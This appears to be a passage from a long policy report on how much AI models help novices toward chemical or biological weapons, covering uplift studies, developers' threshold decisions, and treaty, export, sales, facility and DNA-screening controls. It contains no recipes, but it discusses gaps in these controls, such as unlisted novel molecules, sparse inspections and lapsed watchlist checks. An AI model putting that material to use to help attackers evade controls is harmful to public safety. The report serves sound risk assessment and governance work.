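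A model can also give some help and still be found to provide "no material uplift." In chemistry, the model improved the operational side of existing plans but not their science. In at least one field, the results for creating plans and for revising them moved significantly in opposite directions. A model that greatly helped people write new plans but did nothing for existing ones would not provide material uplift under the rule, although a real attacker might only need help writing a new plan.

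Amazon responded to the radiological result by changing the model's training and its content filters. When it repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### The laboratory trial

Tests based on plans and written answers leave out the physical work. The largest public test of physical work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, each with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Everyone took a four-hour lesson in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 participants to work with AI and the internet and 76 to work with the internet alone. They blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, for the second group.

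The participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they represented the kinds of work involved in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used non-hazardous materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody practised the process from beginning to end.

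Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. They worked alone, and the people who assessed their samples did not know which group each participant was in. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests) turned off.

The researchers' main question, registered in advance, was whether more people would complete the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus) if they had AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

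The secondary results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the others, of whom 55.3% succeeded. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate in all but one, the final step of DNA assembly.

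How people used the models may explain part of the weak main result. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model, and people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

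The trial is limited as evidence about today's models because it used models from mid-2025, and participants could use them only through ordinary chat interfaces, without specialised tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, was one of the funders, though the funders had no authority over the design.

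### Reading a non-significant result

Because so few people in either group finished, the trial does not rule out the possibility that AI helps novices in the laboratory.

In the main result, the AI group's success rate was 79% of the other group's (ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with AI having cut the success rate by about three-quarters, made no difference, or more than doubled it.

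The significance test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to AI if AI made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant if this probability is below 5%. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result. Twelve would not have been enough, even though the AI group's success rate would have been more than double the internet group's (15.6% against 6.6%).

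A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks, and about 150 people would have been enough to detect a difference of that size. Experts and experienced forecasters had also expected higher success rates, of 12% and 27%. With the low rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

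Whether the cell results are statistically significant depends on which participants are counted. With everyone included, the p-value was 5.9%, just above the 5% cut-off. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, AI users succeeded 79.7% of the time and the others 62.5%, and the p-value fell to 2.5%. The effect was almost the same size in both analyses. Neither result is strong evidence on its own, because leaving out people who dropped out can make the groups less comparable, and the researchers did not correct for having tested several tasks.

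Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. They devised this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test, but the estimate is still the most informative single figure from the trial. It suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for the AI models and users tested.

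### Why the computer and laboratory results differ

Zhang and colleagues found large uplift and Hong and colleagues found little, although both compared novices with internet users and used models from the same few months. Both estimates are imprecise, so chance may explain some of the gap, but the studies also measured different things.

A written task requires only a correct answer, while laboratory work also requires a person to carry it out by hand over days or weeks, and one mistake may ruin the work. A model can explain a procedure without giving the user the dexterity to perform it or the ability to notice when it is going wrong. Participants' preference for YouTube fits this explanation, since a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to put into words.

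The two studies' results are consistent where they overlap. The early steps of a laboratory task, which include researching methods and choosing materials, are much like the computer work Zhang's participants did. Hong's AI group was more likely to begin the tasks and got further through them. A model could therefore multiply a novice's chance of answering a question correctly while hardly changing that novice's chance of completing the experiment.

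It is uncertain how long that gap will last. According to a later analysis described by Chan and colleagues, researchers have overstated the barrier of practical know-how, and newer models can guide a user accurately through such work. The trial gives some support to the first claim, because more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, a task that specialists had expected to depend on learning from a mentor. Automation could matter too, since in three laboratory experiments that Chan and colleagues describe, a robot assembled DNA using scripts written by an OpenAI model, which replaced some of the handwork.

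### What the studies assumed about materials

Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped and stocked laboratory. Participants had to pick the right items from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, but the DNA fragments were ready-made. Because nobody had to find a supplier, pass a customer check or explain what an order was for, the trial measured skill without testing the effect of controls on materials.

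The 5% to 7% of participants who completed the trial's central tasks had the materials and equipment already in place, so the figure is weak evidence of how many novices could succeed without that help. The trial also does not show whether AI would help anyone obtain materials. The only related finding is that the AI group first requested items from the inventory sooner than the other group, but asked for the correct ones about as often.

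The tasks that Zhang and colleagues set involved no materials. Gupta and colleagues required participants to plan how to acquire what they needed on a fixed budget, and one panel of specialists estimated the chance that the security forces would stop the plot. Existing controls could therefore affect the scores, but only as far as the specialists thought of them and judged their strength correctly. The specialists also rated each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, so a plan that would have failed at the first supplier could still score well on production. They considered the obstacles together only when they rated the whole plan.

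No participant in these three studies tried to buy a controlled item, so the results cannot show how often a licence check or a refused order would stop someone a model had helped.

### The thin evidence on chemicals

Most of this research concerns biology. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies with human participants. Eight covered only biology, one covered mainly biology, and one covered all four kinds of weapon. None was a laboratory trial in chemistry. The developers' own testing also leans toward biology. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of that model, contains about one page on chemical risks and about nine on biological tests.

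Gupta's chemical trial is therefore the main public evidence from a controlled comparison, and it tested plans rather than practical work. Chan and colleagues describe systems built on GPT-4 that planned and ran ordinary chemical reactions on automated equipment. These demonstrations are evidence of ability in chemistry but not of uplift, because they did not compare people with and without AI.

OpenAI uses biological tests as its indicator for chemical weapons. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but Gupta's results suggest that it is a poor way to estimate chemical uplift. Specialists rated one model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of chemical cases but only 19% of biological ones. A developer who looked only at the biological results would have underestimated how well the model explained chemistry.

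### From results to decisions

Anthropic uses all these kinds of results, rather than any single test, to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. The standard of proof has depended on the threshold.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a trial on acquiring biological weapons with only eight to ten people in each group. According to Gupta's survey, the uplift was 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, though groups of that size cannot give a precise figure. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the two models explains that the company released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help described in the non-novel threshold.

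Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached the non-novel threshold (CB-1) but not the novel threshold (CB-2). The reasoning about the novel threshold relies on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. In Anthropic's view, these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 could replace scarce human experts.

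The earlier judgements were uncertain. Anthropic called the decision for Claude Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". The "shifting goalpost" problem returns if each decision relies on the one before.

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Claude Fable 5, which reduces the consequences of a mistake. Much of its planned response to the novel threshold may already be in place.

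Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, but Fable has strong biological safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. Anthropic again judged the model below the novel threshold.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of Anthropic's expert exercises. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In two research scenarios with 16 participants each, 13 people in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and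 misjudged which technical details mattered. Anthropic's case rests mainly on this poor judgement, since the time the model saved was already large and growing.

Mowshowitz, a writer who regularly reviews these system cards, agrees with the decision and thinks most such decisions turn out well. He objects that Anthropic does not say what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. He also expects that eventually a model will improve abruptly, or somebody will find a way around the failures that limit current models, and he is "not convinced" that the current method would catch this in advance. The tests are good at detecting that a new model is somewhat better than the last, but less suited to predicting when a known weakness will stop mattering.

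Zhang's results give this doubt some support. The novices in that study got much less from the models than the models could produce alone, so a better way of using an existing model could sharply improve people's performance. A developer that tests only before releasing a new model could miss this change.

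## Controls on toxic chemicals and their precursors

None of the participants in those uplift studies had to buy a controlled chemical. A real attacker could face four kinds of control, each aimed at different people: an international treaty, export licences, rules on sales to the public, and security requirements at sites that hold dangerous chemicals. The evidence for these controls is mostly counts of inspections and reports, because prevented attacks seldom leave a record.

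### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and members must destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that they comply.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose rather than by a list of chemicals. Under this *general purpose criterion*, any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A factory may therefore keep a large stock of a poisonous chemical for making plastics, but even a small amount of the same chemical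 is a weapon if someone intends to harm people with it. Inspectors can check types and quantities, and a stock far larger than a plant's business requires suggests another purpose.

The rule applies even to toxins that are not on any of the Convention's lists. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that Alexei Navalny, the late Russian opposition leader, had been poisoned with one. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the Director-General wrote in reply that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin or method of production.

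The lists, called schedules, determine what members must declare and which sites inspectors visit. A fourth category covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making listed ones.

| Category | What it covers | OPCW inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, and close relatives, with little or no peaceful use | 11 |
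| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make on a large scale | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Toxic chemicals and precursors that industry makes on a large scale | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | Plants that make unlisted organic chemicals | 130 |

The rules are strictest for Schedule 1. A member may make these chemicals only in small amounts, for research, medicine or protective work such as testing gas masks, and may not send them to countries outside the Convention. For the other categories, companies report their activities to a national office, which sends the OPCW a declaration every year. Inspectors then visit some of the declared plants, compare the equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 production.

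A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not. No member did so in the Convention's first 25 years. An accusation strains diplomatic relations, and a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

These rules apply to governments, so each member must pass laws that make the Convention's prohibitions binding on people and companies, including terrorist groups and lone poisoners. The Director-General calls national implementation, together with the capacity to protect citizens, "the most effective preventive measure". Much of the Convention's value against the attackers who worry AI developers therefore depends on how well each country writes and enforces its own laws.

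The Convention's clearest success is against declared stockpiles. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its own, which was also the last that any member had declared. But inspectors who check plants against declarations learn little about undeclared plants. The Convention's clearest failure is Syria. Koblentz (2026) recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the OPCW verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile by 2014, but President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons. The OPCW has since concluded that Assad's government withheld information about the extent of its programme, which may have involved more than 100 locations. As of March 2026, the OPCW had resolved only seven of the 26 problems it had found in Syria's declarations.

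The OPCW also inspects few of the several thousand plants it could visit. It carried out 200 inspections in 39 countries in 2025 and planned 210 for 2026, but the Director-General warned that rising costs and poor security in some countries might prevent it from reaching that number. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supports a return to 241 a year, the number the OPCW plans for 2027. According to Koblentz, the United States has also halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

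### Export licences and the Australia Group

In 1984 a United Nations investigation found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. Evidence also emerged that Iraq had bought precursors and equipment from Western companies through ordinary trade. Several governments responded by requiring licences to export certain chemicals, but their lists of controlled chemicals differed, which weakened all the controls. In 1985, at Australia's suggestion, these governments began meeting to align their lists.

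The Australia Group is an informal arrangement of 43 participants, including the European Union, with no inspectors or legal power over its members. Members agree on common lists of precursors, chemical manufacturing equipment and related technology, and each enforces them through its own licensing law. Exporters must tell the licensing office who will receive the goods and how they will be used. Members inform one another when they refuse a licence, and a member considering essentially the same sale must first consult the one that refused it.

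In addition to the lists, export controls include "catch-all" rules based on the buyer's purpose. These require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the government has warned, that the buyer may use it for chemical or biological weapons.

Export licensing mainly hinders governments and well-funded groups that need foreign supplies. It does little to stop someone who buys from a domestic seller. Iraq's purchases are good evidence of what can happen without coordinated licensing, but it is harder to show how much the present system prevents. Governments keep most refusals confidential, and it is unclear from a refusal alone whether the buyer gave up. Coverage is also incomplete. China, which has the world's largest chemical industry, has its own export controls but does not belong to the Australia Group.

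The controls cover technical information as well as goods, but exempt information that is already public. Much of what a language model learns from textbooks and journals is therefore exempt, although governments have begun to apply export law to AI models themselves.

### Sales to the public

Domestic rules must deal with chemicals that have ordinary uses in homes, farms and workshops. The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, is a detailed example. It covers precursors of homemade explosives rather than poisons, but the problem is similar, because a complete ban would inconvenience a great many innocent buyers.

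The regulation has two lists. Members of the public may not buy, possess or use chemicals on the first list above set concentrations. Each country may license exceptions for some of these chemicals. Before granting a licence, officials must consider why the applicant needs the chemical, how they will store it, and any criminal record. Businesses that use the chemicals in their work do not need a licence, but the seller must check who they are and what their trade is. Chemicals on the second list stay on general sale.

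For both lists, sellers and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction to the authorities within 24 hours. A transaction is suspicious if there are reasonable grounds to think that the buyer intends to make explosives illegally, so shop staff have to judge why a customer wants a listed product. Companies must also report significant losses and thefts within 24 hours.

These rules target individuals and small groups who have no industrial supplier, so of the four controls they apply most directly to the "novice" in the AI thresholds. A seller's report can also start a police investigation, even after the sale. The European Commission reviewed the 2013 version of the regulation and credited it with reducing the amount of these chemicals on the market and helping authorities investigate suspicious incidents. It also found that countries applied the rules unevenly and that terrorists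 had changed their methods, so the EU tightened the law. Reporting still depends on a shop assistant or a marketplace's software detecting a suspicious purchase, and the Commission's findings do not establish how often that happens.

### The American programme that lapsed

In 2007, the US Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a programme for sites that made, used or stored dangerous chemicals in bulk. Senator Gary Peters traced its origins to the September 11 attacks and the Oklahoma City bombing, and said it aimed to keep terrorists from stealing common chemicals or turning them into weapons. The programme also covered sabotage and deliberate releases.

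The most thorough official account of the programme is *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor for Congress. The programme listed more than 300 "chemicals of interest". A site that held one above a set amount had to report it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which then judged how dangerous an attack there would be. Of about 45,000 chemical facilities in the country, CISA rated some 3,200 as high-risk. Each of these had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, on matters such as fences, access, cyber security and background checks. Inspectors were supposed to return every two years, and CISA could order a site to correct its failings. The law exempted some places, including public water systems and military sites.

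Companies could do most of this themselves, but they have no access to the government's terrorist watchlist. CISA therefore began checking their staff against it in December 2015, first at the most dangerous sites and from 2019 at all high-risk sites.

Congress had to keep renewing the programme's temporary legal authority. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years. Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reports that Senator Rand Paul then blocked quick passage in the Senate, which left for its summer recess. The authority expired on 28 July.

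CISA could no longer require sites to report their chemicals, admit inspectors or follow their security plans. The watchlist checks ended too. About 100 inspectors moved to a voluntary programme called ChemLock, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. Murray (2023), who ran chemical security at CISA, called ChemLock "in no way a replacement" in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*. Murray estimated that at least 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals in the first four months of the lapse, and CISA did not know where those facilities were.

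Before the programme lapsed, CISA carried out about 160 inspections a month. In more than a third of them, inspectors found security gaps, such as missing background checks, and made companies correct them. The watchlist checks covered about 500,000 people and produced 13 matches. A match does not prove that someone was planning an attack, and the figures do not measure how many people the checks deterred from applying for a job.

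CISA was campaigning for renewal when it published some of these figures. Murray argued that the agency would "likely" have found a known or suspected terrorist during the first four months of the lapse. But thirteen matches in about seven and a half years averages one every seven months, so the chance of a match in four months was roughly even.

Nobody has measured how the lapse affected security. CISA told GAO in June 2026 that it had not assessed the effects. GAO wanted to analyse the programme's old inspection records, but found that CISA had not kept them in a reliable form. Officials and companies agree that the loss of watchlist checks is the most serious gap, though the company view comes from interviews with six firms and three trade associations, all with experience of the programme.

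ChemLock, the voluntary replacement, has shrunk as well. CISA had 214 active staff supporting chemical security at the end of the 2024 fiscal year and 52 a year later. It has stopped most of ChemLock's on-site assessments. The agency drafted a new assessment of risks to the chemical industry in February 2025, but the draft is on hold while the administration reviews the policy behind it. The last completed assessment dates from 2015.

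Congress had not restored the programme when GAO reported in September 2026, and there is no sign of a later law that did. The House Rules Committee's *Garbarino Amendment* proposed $70 million to run it, and 3E, a trade publisher, describes an attempt to revive it through the annual defence bill.

GAO recommended a smaller step, that CISA find a way to offer voluntary watchlist checks and ask Congress for new powers if it needed them. The old checks had cost about $500,000 a year. The Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation, citing legal, privacy and resource problems, and asked GAO to treat it as already fulfilled by the department's existing services. GAO disagreed, because those services do not give companies access to the watchlist.

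The marginal risk from an AI model depends on the controls in force. A developer that tested a model in 2022 and assumed that CFATS kept chemical plants secure would have had to revise its risk estimate when the program lapsed in 2023, even if the model had not changed.

### Lists, purposes and new molecules

A list is easy to apply because a customs officer or sales clerk can check a name without guessing what the customer has in mind. It also lets an honest company find out its duties in advance. But a list covers only the chemicals its drafters thought of. Control by purpose covers every chemical, including those nobody has yet made, but officials cannot observe intentions directly. Without some outward sign of intent, they often cannot apply the rule until after an attack or a tip-off.

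The Convention prohibits chemicals according to their purpose but monitors them mostly by list. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from a group that the schedules did not then include. The general purpose criterion already made it illegal to use the agent as a weapon, but the special duties to declare Schedule 1 chemicals did not cover it. Members voted to add such agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020.

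Software that proposes new molecules could make such gaps more common. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues reported that a commercial drug-discovery model had proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, though they synthesized none of them. The Convention would already ban any of these molecules if it were made as a weapon. But the molecule would not necessarily trigger a declaration, an export licence requirement or a question from a supplier, because those checks mostly apply to listed chemicals.

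This problem is limited in several ways. A prediction of toxicity can be wrong, and a molecule designed on a computer must still be made and turned into a weapon. Some schedule entries cover whole families of related chemicals, so a molecule that nobody has made may already be on a list, and a new one may still require a controlled precursor. Novelty also helps a person with little training less than it helps a government laboratory, because whoever invents a chemical must find out whether it can be made and whether it acts as the software predicted. The gap therefore matters most for skilled and well-funded groups. These resemble the teams in Anthropic's novel threshold, although few chemical attacks would cause harm on the scale that threshold is meant to cover.

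Governments could add more chemicals to the control lists, but every addition creates work for legitimate companies and for the officials who check them. They could also control wider families of chemicals, or rely more on catch-all rules and sellers' checks on their customers. These rules and checks would depend more on judging the buyer's purpose, and the people making that judgement usually see only one order.

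### What the OPCW has done about AI

The OPCW's main work on AI came from a temporary group of 15 experts, who served through 2025 and met in The Hague and Shanghai. Their report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in March and contains 16 recommendations. The experts relied on published research and 26 presentations, and did not run their own uplift study.

They found that AI tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. They also doubt that purchase records will remain as informative, because monitoring who buys chemicals and equipment "may provide only a partial picture" as laboratories become more automated and customers operate them remotely. They suggest identity checks and activity logs at the laboratories to complement the older controls.

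The report also recommends that the OPCW keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, talk to them about the Convention, and develop warning signs of misuse for national authorities. It further recommends using AI to anticipate threats that the schedules may not capture. This could help governments update their lists sooner, but the results would need careful protection because they would also be useful to an attacker.

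Most of the other recommendations concern the OPCW's own work. The experts want software that turns declarations into searchable data and flags inconsistencies for a human to review, as well as better simulations for training inspectors. The OPCW carries out about 200 inspections a year, so choosing sites better could help a good deal. However, software that compares declarations would have the same difficulty the inspectors had in Syria if a government left out a whole site.

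The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, as the experts acknowledge, so it cannot require a developer to test a model or block an answer. The experts' recommendations are only advice, and in March 2026 they still needed formal adoption by the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board and then the Director-General's endorsement.

In 2025 the OPCW introduced an AI-supported system that monitors scientific publications, patents and news for relevant technology. It has also run a research challenge, funded by the European Union and Britain, to find uses for AI in its own work. Member states have mostly discussed AI in general terms. At their annual conference in November 2025, South Korea described AI as both a useful tool for peaceful chemistry and a source of risk, in its statement *The 30th Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). China hosted a four-day workshop on AI and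 chemical safety in September 2026, where a vice minister offered to help develop shared AI tools for enforcing the chemical weapons ban, according to People's Daily's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026).

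## Controls on pathogens and synthetic DNA

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors and no equivalent of the OPCW, so most practical control over pathogens comes from national law. Governments decide who may hold dangerous organisms and which experiments to fund. More recently, they have begun to set rules for the sale of synthetic DNA, which a skilled laboratory can use to make some viruses without a natural sample.

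### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has joined, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological weapons. Like the chemical treaty, it uses a general purpose criterion, under which a member may keep a microbe or toxin if the type and quantity suit medical, protective or other peaceful work. The ban therefore applies to newly designed organisms without an amendment.

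Members of the Biological Weapons Convention do not have to open their laboratories to anyone. They have agreed to exchange yearly reports on their high-security laboratories and defence research, but many governments send none, and nobody verifies the reports. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia was the first to use this procedure, in 2022, when it complained about American support for laboratories in Ukraine. The Council rejected its request for an investigation.

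The Soviet Union ratified the Convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned of its scale mainly from defectors. Members later spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and military secrets. The technical part of that argument has some merit, because vaccine plants and weapons plants can use the same equipment, and counting stocks of organisms reveals little because they multiply. But even imperfect inspections would force a cheating government to hide or explain its suspicious sites.

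In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance with the Convention. Such a system would need reliable data, which the Convention does not require members to supply.

Against an individual attacker, the useful part of the Convention is the duty it places on each member to outlaw biological weapons at home.

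### Permission to hold a pathogen

In the United States, a laboratory needs permission to hold a select agent. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the programme, which covers roughly 60 agents, including the Ebola virus, the bacterium that causes anthrax, and toxins such as ricin. A laboratory must register, appoint an official responsible for compliance, and write plans for security, safety and emergencies. Government inspectors examine the laboratory before its registration is granted or renewed, and may also visit unannounced. A registration lasts up to three years.

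The FBI checks criminal, immigration and terrorism records for everyone who will have access to select agents. The law bars some people outright, including fugitives and people convicted of serious crimes. The laboratory must keep an inventory, get approval before sending an agent elsewhere, and report any theft, loss or release. For the most dangerous agents, it must also keep assessing whether its staff are suitable. Holding a select agent without registration is a crime.

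These rules are a strong barrier to the "novice" in the AI thresholds, who can use a model to learn what a laboratory does with a pathogen but not to pass an FBI check. The rules protect less well against people who already have access. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters of 2001, though he died before any trial. Registered laboratories also make mistakes. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had for years been sending out live anthrax bacteria that it believed were dead, and that nearly 200 laboratories had received them.

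The select agent rules also cover the genomes of certain viruses and the genes for certain toxins, so anyone who makes or holds them needs authorisation (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In 2004, Congress made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law defined the virus partly by its genetic similarity to known strains. That definition arguably included the much milder virus used in smallpox vaccine, and DNA companies worried that an ordinary order might involve them in a serious felony. In 2006, a federal advisory board recommended repealing the law.

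Britain controls possession through Part 7 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. Anyone who intends to keep a listed pathogen or toxin must notify the Home Secretary beforehand. The police can then inspect the premises, require better security and demand the names of everyone with access. The Home Secretary can bar a particular person or order the laboratory to dispose of its stock. The American system, by contrast, requires advance approval for each laboratory and each person. Separate British safety laws govern how laboratories contain the organisms.

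### Research the US government will not fund

Permission to hold a pathogen does not determine which experiments a laboratory may carry out with it. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. The detailed rules followed in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026.

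The policy bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Research with only the potential to produce such an outcome can still receive funding, but a new national review body must first check that the planned work will stay outside the ban. The policy also bans funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, or with foreign institutions or people of concern.

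Much of the enforcement depends on researchers' own statements. Scientists must declare in writing whether a proposal falls into either category, and their institution must certify the answer. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. If funded work unexpectedly falls into the banned category, the scientist must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

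Earlier American policies applied to listed pathogens, while this one applies to any biological agent, depending on the likely result of the experiment. As with chemicals, such a rule can cover unlisted agents, but researchers and officials must predict how an experiment will turn out. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, thinks the possible interpretations "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The director of the National Institutes of Health, Jay Bhattacharya, replies in an article quoted by Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) that some categories of research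 are "too risky to pursue".

The ban mostly does not cover privately funded research, although institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report any such work each year. The government acknowledges that it would need a new law to stop this work. The ban also mostly does not cover research done entirely on computers, including the use of software to design new biological agents, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments that combine AI and biology.

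As of early December 2026, the policy is only partly in place. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. The policy sets a deadline of 17 November for guidance to research institutions, but elsewhere gives agencies until 16 January 2027 to issue their implementing rules. Until the suspension ends, a laboratory may have permission to hold a pathogen but be unable to use federal money for its planned experiment. The select agent rules remain unchanged.

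### How a DNA order is screened

Synthesis companies make DNA to order from a sequence that the customer submits. In 2002 researchers in New York reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from a natural virus. Securing existing samples was therefore no longer enough to control access to such viruses. Some companies had already begun checking orders, and in 2009 five of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening procedure.

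When a laboratory orders a gene, the supplier's software compares it with databases of known sequences. Under the 2010 US guidance, the software flagged an order if its closest match was a regulated pathogen or toxin. This method produces many false alarms because dangerous organisms share most of their basic genes with harmless relatives. Later policies therefore focus on *sequences of concern*, stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a pathogen's ability to cause disease or a toxin's ability to poison.

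The supplier also checks the customer. For most orders it only needs to confirm that the customer exists, but for a sequence of concern it needs evidence of a legitimate use. It might look at the laboratory's affiliation and published work, or ask the university's biosafety officer. It also looks for inconsistencies, such as a stated purpose that does not fit the customer's job.

If the software flags an order, an expert reviews the match and can accept the order, refuse it, or ask for more information about the customer. Vaccine developers and diagnostic laboratories have good reasons to order sequences of concern, so a match alone is weak evidence of harmful intent. The decision often depends on the customer check, which involves more judgement than the sequence check and is harder to standardise.

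Under American guidance, a company that cannot resolve its doubts about an order should contact the FBI, which has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction in each field office. Finally, the company keeps a record of the order. The 2010 guidance recommended keeping it for eight years because prosecutors have that long to bring charges under the main law against possessing biological agents without a peaceful purpose. Investigators can use the record to trace an order even if nobody found it suspicious at the time.

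Screening DNA orders is useful against AI-assisted attackers because it applies when they try to turn information into physical material. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not test screening, since the participants received their DNA ready-made. Screening also does not stop anyone from stealing a pathogen sample or collecting one from nature.

### The American policy of November 2026

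For most of this history, screening in the United States was voluntary. The first federal requirement came in the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) only from suppliers that met its standards, and was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days after that date, Executive Order 14292 ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

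After 18 months, on 5 November 2026, the White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). The policy requires recipients of federal life sciences funding, and anyone to whom they pass that funding, to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from certified "Adherent Suppliers", according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation.

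| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a supplier complies | The supplier's own statement | Certification, with tests by the government |
| Screening software | Chosen by the supplier | Verified by NIST |
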